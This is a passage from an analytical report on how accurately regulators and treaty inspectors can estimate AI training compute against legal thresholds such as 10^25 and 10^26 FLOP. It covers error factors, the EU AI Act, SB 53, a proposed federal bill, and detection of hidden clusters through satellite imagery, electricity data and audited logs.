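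A run of 10^26 FLOP would be only 2.5% of what the fleet could have done in those 100 days. The calculation may have used too high a share of chips or too high a utilization. If the chips averaged 10% utilization because of reinforcement learning, the same run would have occupied 10% of the fleet, which is within the assumed range. The disclosure doesn't include chip-hours, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

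The loss figures give some clues about which models share the same pre-training, but they don't convert directly into compute, because a better training method can reduce loss without any extra compute. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.250 for both Mythos Preview, from April, and Claude Fable 5, from June, which would be natural if Anthropic built both on one pretrained model. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained version of Fable 5 and not a new model. If so, a full count of the compute for Fable 5.2 has to include Fable 5's original training.

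Nesov's revision of an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 series shows how errors in an outside estimate can reinforce each other. The earlier guess was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about what 50,000 H100s can do in three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilization. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips to 25,000 and assumed 16-bit training, which together cut the estimate by a factor of four. The assumed model design also changed, from 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter to 450 billion and 60. The usual formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the old design and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the new one, which fits the lower estimate.

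If two independent links each had an error factor of 2, the combined factor would be 2.7. Here both corrections went in the same direction, so they multiplied. Nesov also cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The new figures are still guesses. Nesov chose the Opus figure to fit under 10^26 FLOP, so the disclosure can't independently confirm it.

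## Whether the estimates can enforce a legal or treaty threshold

Suppose a regulator estimates that a model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the legal threshold is 10^26. If the estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true figure, which is roughly the accuracy an outsider can achieve from a company's computing capacity, there is still a 15% chance that the model is below the threshold. The estimate is a good enough reason to write to the developer, but a weak basis for a fine.

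### Current and proposed thresholds

Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

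Outside estimates cannot help enforce the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilization in 16-bit format, that much compute takes about 70,000 H100-hours, which eight chips can supply in a year. The Commission chose training compute partly because it is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", and the Commission relies on their estimates.

The developer has to estimate a model's total training compute to within 30% before the main training run begins. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. The whole margin falls under the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues add that the rules need to define more clearly when a developer is "reasonably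 certain" that a model will cross the threshold.

Because the threshold creates a presumption, the Commission doesn't have to prove that a model above it is dangerous, though the developer can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, so it doesn't always have to resolve a dispute over compute. But if it relies on the presumption, it still has to establish that the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

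California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. California's law, SB 53, passed in 2025. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices, and government bodies can then check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the important early decisions in implementing the law.

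Congress may replace these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would impose different duties on developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

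In October, Politico published a leaked draft of another federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that both bills would override the main state laws on frontier AI. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department. If the developer denied that its model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the government would presumably need better evidence than an estimate from satellite images.

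### The argument over 10^25

David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, said in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He argued that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, EconoTimes reported. The proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models.

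Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the lower threshold four days later. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish said a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also argued that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers. Anthropic can't see its competitors' data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models may fall between the two thresholds.

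This addresses the suspicion that Anthropic wants a rule that burdens only its competitors, but not the complaint about small companies. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. If final runs take 10 to 25% of a company's R&D compute, a company training one such model a year spends roughly $56 million to $140 million on R&D compute, which few startups do today.

The stronger part of Sacks's objection is his claim about what will "eventually" happen. If a dollar buys 35% more computing power each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same run will cost about $3 million in five years. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by reviewing the threshold regularly or by exempting small developers from some duties. Sacks's hundredfold gap also overstates how far many current models are above the proposed threshold, since most Claude models released in 2026 used at most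 ten times that amount of compute.

### Turning an error factor into a decision

Let *E* be the estimate, *T* the threshold and *f* the error factor at 90% probability. If the errors have a log-normal distribution, the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold is

*P = Φ(1.645 × ln(E/T) ÷ ln f)*

Φ(z) is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The table shows the result for four error factors: 1.3, from treating the Commission's margin as a 90% interval; 1.9, for an outsider who also knows what share of its chips the company used; 3, for an outsider who must guess that share; and 10, for Epoch AI's "Likely" class.

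| Estimate ÷ threshold | f = 1.3 | f = 1.9 | f = 3 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 4% | 15% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 96% | 85% | 69% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | over 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance on each side. To be 95% sure that a model is above the threshold, the regulator therefore needs an estimate of at least the threshold times the error factor *f*. For a threshold of 10^26, the estimate must be at least 3 × 10^26 if *f* is 3, but only 1.3 × 10^26 if *f* is 1.3. To be 99% sure, the regulator needs at least 4.7 × 10^26 if *f* is 3, or 1.45 × 10^26 if *f* is 1.3.

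An estimate between *T/f* and *T × f*, where *T* is the threshold and *f* is the error factor, can prompt an inspection but can't establish at 95% confidence whether a training run crossed the threshold. With an error factor of 3, this range runs from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the EU threshold and from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for California's. The two ranges almost meet, so nearly every estimate between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP is inconclusive for one of the thresholds.

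Many well-known models fall in that range. The next table applies an error factor of 3 to outside estimates of their training compute, including the two conflicting figures for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Chance it exceeds 10^25 | Chance it exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 87% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10^25 | 99% | 15% |
| GPT-4.5, lower figure | 6.4 × 10^25 | over 99% | 25% |
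| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, higher figure | 2.6 × 10^26 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Outside estimates are good enough to show that all of these models except GPT-4 exceed the EU threshold. For California's threshold, they are good enough only for Grok 4. The percentages depend on the central estimate being sound, and the two rows for GPT-4.5 show how much they can change when it isn't.

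The right cutoff also depends on how harmful false accusations and missed violations would be. If 20 developers each trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold, a regulator who treated every estimate above 10^26 as a violation would wrongly accuse about three of them. Raising the cutoff to 3 × 10^26 would make a false accusation very unlikely, but the regulator would miss 73% of models that actually used 2 × 10^26.

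If the regulator only wants to ask questions, it can act on any estimate above 3.3 × 10^25. It would miss fewer than 1% of the models that used 2 × 10^26, but it would also write to about 15 of the 20 developers below the threshold. That is acceptable if a reply takes a day, but not if each letter starts a lengthy investigation.

All these figures assume that the regulator knows nothing else. Developers who know the threshold may plan their runs to stay just under it. If they do, a model with estimated compute slightly above the threshold is more likely to have actual compute below it than the formula implies.

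### How a lower threshold changes the task

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations makes it easier to show that a leading model is covered, because the estimate is further above the threshold. But it also makes undeclared runs harder to rule out, because a smaller run uses a smaller share of a company's chips. The table assumes 40% utilization in 16-bit format.

| Size of run | H100-hours | Share of a year's chip-hours, 100,000 H100s | Share of a year's chip-hours, 1 million H100s |
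|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^27 | 700 million | 80% | 8% |

A fleet of a million H100s supplies enough chip-hours for a 10^25 FLOP training run in seven hours, or about 0.08% of a year. Outsiders can't estimate such a fleet's annual capacity to within even 10%, so they can't detect the run from the total.

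This may not matter much for a law about released models, because the public can see that the models exist and the regulator can ask their developers for records. A treaty that bans training is harder to enforce, because inspectors also have to look for models that nobody has announced.

### Limits on computing capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. The four that name thresholds are the three described earlier and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

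| Proposal | Ban above | License or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP in total, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

In 16-bit format, 10^17 FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 100 H100s, and 10^20 FLOP/s is that of about 100,000. Checking a limit on speed requires only the number and type of chips, so an estimate can be conclusive much closer to the limit than an estimate of total training compute can. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power have a 90% probability of being within a factor of about 1.5 of the true value. If the chip type is known, an estimate of 15,000 H100s would therefore give 95% confidence that a site exceeds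 a cap of 10,000. An estimate of total training compute has to be three times the threshold to give the same confidence.

This advantage applies only to sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the third to fail first as thresholds drop. Inspectors can supervise known chips one by one and, as a last resort, shut down a whole facility. They can track new chips from the factory. Hidden chips are harder to find because a small data center looks much like any other building with air conditioning.

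The evidence for a 10-megawatt detection limit comes mostly from one computer program, which Joshua Clymer built to classify buildings in satellite images. In its test sample, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to determine the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think concealment could make even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to rule out.

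At 40% utilization in 16-bit format, the roughly 10,000 H100s in a 10-megawatt data center would take 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, almost ten months to perform 10^26 and eight years to perform 10^27. Satellite detection would therefore work fairly well for enforcing a ban at 10^27 FLOP, but it offers much less protection at 10^26 and very little at 10^25.

Better training methods further reduce the cluster size that inspectors need to monitor. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish algorithmic improvements because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails if clusters too small to be monitored can also exploit the improvements.

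Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site. Outside estimates are well suited to supporting a request for one, because the country making the request has to explain why the site looks suspicious but doesn't yet have to prove how many operations the computers there performed.

### Finding undeclared sites from electricity data

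Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. The two eight-chip servers in such a cluster are together rated at 20.4 kilowatts, and Parshall assumes they draw about 80% of that. Cooling adds roughly 60%, bringing the total to about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households use.

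If such a cluster has its own meter, its pattern of electricity use stands out. Parshall looks at the average load and the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a training cluster runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six typically had a load factor above 0.9. A utility could list such customers for inspectors to visit.

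Utilities already search for loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that a utility can trace stolen power to a small site, but it doesn't show that a utility can tell what a paying customer uses electricity for.

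When a cluster shares a meter with a much larger electricity user, the load factor no longer identifies it. Parshall therefore calculates how many sites inspectors would have to visit at random. If *k* of *N* possible sites contain part of a forbidden training run, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))*

A larger run needs more sites, so inspectors can find it with fewer inspections. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 sites to search for 16-chip clusters and assumes that inspectors have two years. They would need about 24,100 inspections a year to find a run of 10^25 FLOP, 2,600 for 10^26 and 270 for 10^27. Under less favorable assumptions, they would need about 40,000, 6,700 and 800.

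For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration conducts about 30,000 workplace inspections a year. Only the search for a run of 10^25 FLOP would require nearly as many visits, or more. These calculations assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the cluster. If inspectors found it only half the time, they would need twice as many visits.

The two-year period comes from the same reasoning as the nine-month limit on commercial training runs. A treaty that slowed progress in chips and algorithms would make longer runs worthwhile, and Parshall calculates that the best length would be about 740 days. Parshall uses the simulator from Robi Rahman's 2026 paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which examines how training across many sites affects rules based on cluster size.

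How high the chance of detection must be depends on what a violator could gain. Parshall uses a standard result from arms control, which assumes that a rational actor obeys if

*chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)*

A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation if the penalty is four times the gain, but the chance must be 80% if the gain is four times the penalty. A government that expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI might accept a high risk of being caught, so a treaty would need either very reliable detection or severe penalties.

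Parshall's method applies to a country that trusts its own electricity data, and the paper sets aside most questions of privacy law. Finding a single cluster of 16 H100s also wouldn't prove a violation, because a cluster of that size is within the treaty's limit. Inspectors would need the computers' records to show that it was working on the same job as other clusters, in which case the treaty would count them together.

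### Audited logs

The largest error in an outside estimate comes from not knowing what share of a company's chips worked on one model, and the company's own records can remove it. In the log that Dean and Larsen propose, the entry for a research job doesn't have to name the model, so an auditor would calculate a training run's compute by adding up the jobs that share its code and data.

Dean and Larsen judge that a future system with strong auditing could achieve an error of about 6%, but they consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development. The 6% figure refers to how a company divides its compute, so it may not hold for a single training run.

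If it did hold, an auditor could come close to the accuracy the Commission asks of developers. Combining a 6% error in chip-hours with a typical utilization range of 30 to 50% gives an error factor of 1.31 if the auditor knows the number format and 1.54 if not. An auditor who can also see the measured utilization should do better than either.

Ruling out a second, undeclared run is harder. To exclude a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in a fleet of a million H100s, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.92% of a year's chip-hours.

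Random checks could help auditors find jobs that the company logged but mislabeled. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 research projects that supposedly don't make AI more capable, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. In their example, such projects use 4% of the company's compute. Over 100 days, 4% of a million H100s supply 96 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 7% of them. If the run were logged as one of these projects, a sample of 30 would have a 90% chance of including it. The auditor would then have to recognize it from its code and data. Sampling the log can't reveal unlogged work, so auditors would also need an independent count of the chips.

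Replacing training compute with another measure, such as pretraining loss, wouldn't remove the need for access. Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share this loss, and nobody can calculate it from a building's power or a list of chips, so an auditor would have to test the model itself.

Anthropic plans to let independent on-site evaluators monitor its compute figures, but a regulator can't count on every company to volunteer. Dean and Larsen propose that companies first include their disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later publish them in financial reports or under another law with real penalties for false statements. A regulator could then punish a company for a false disclosure without proving exactly how much compute a model used.
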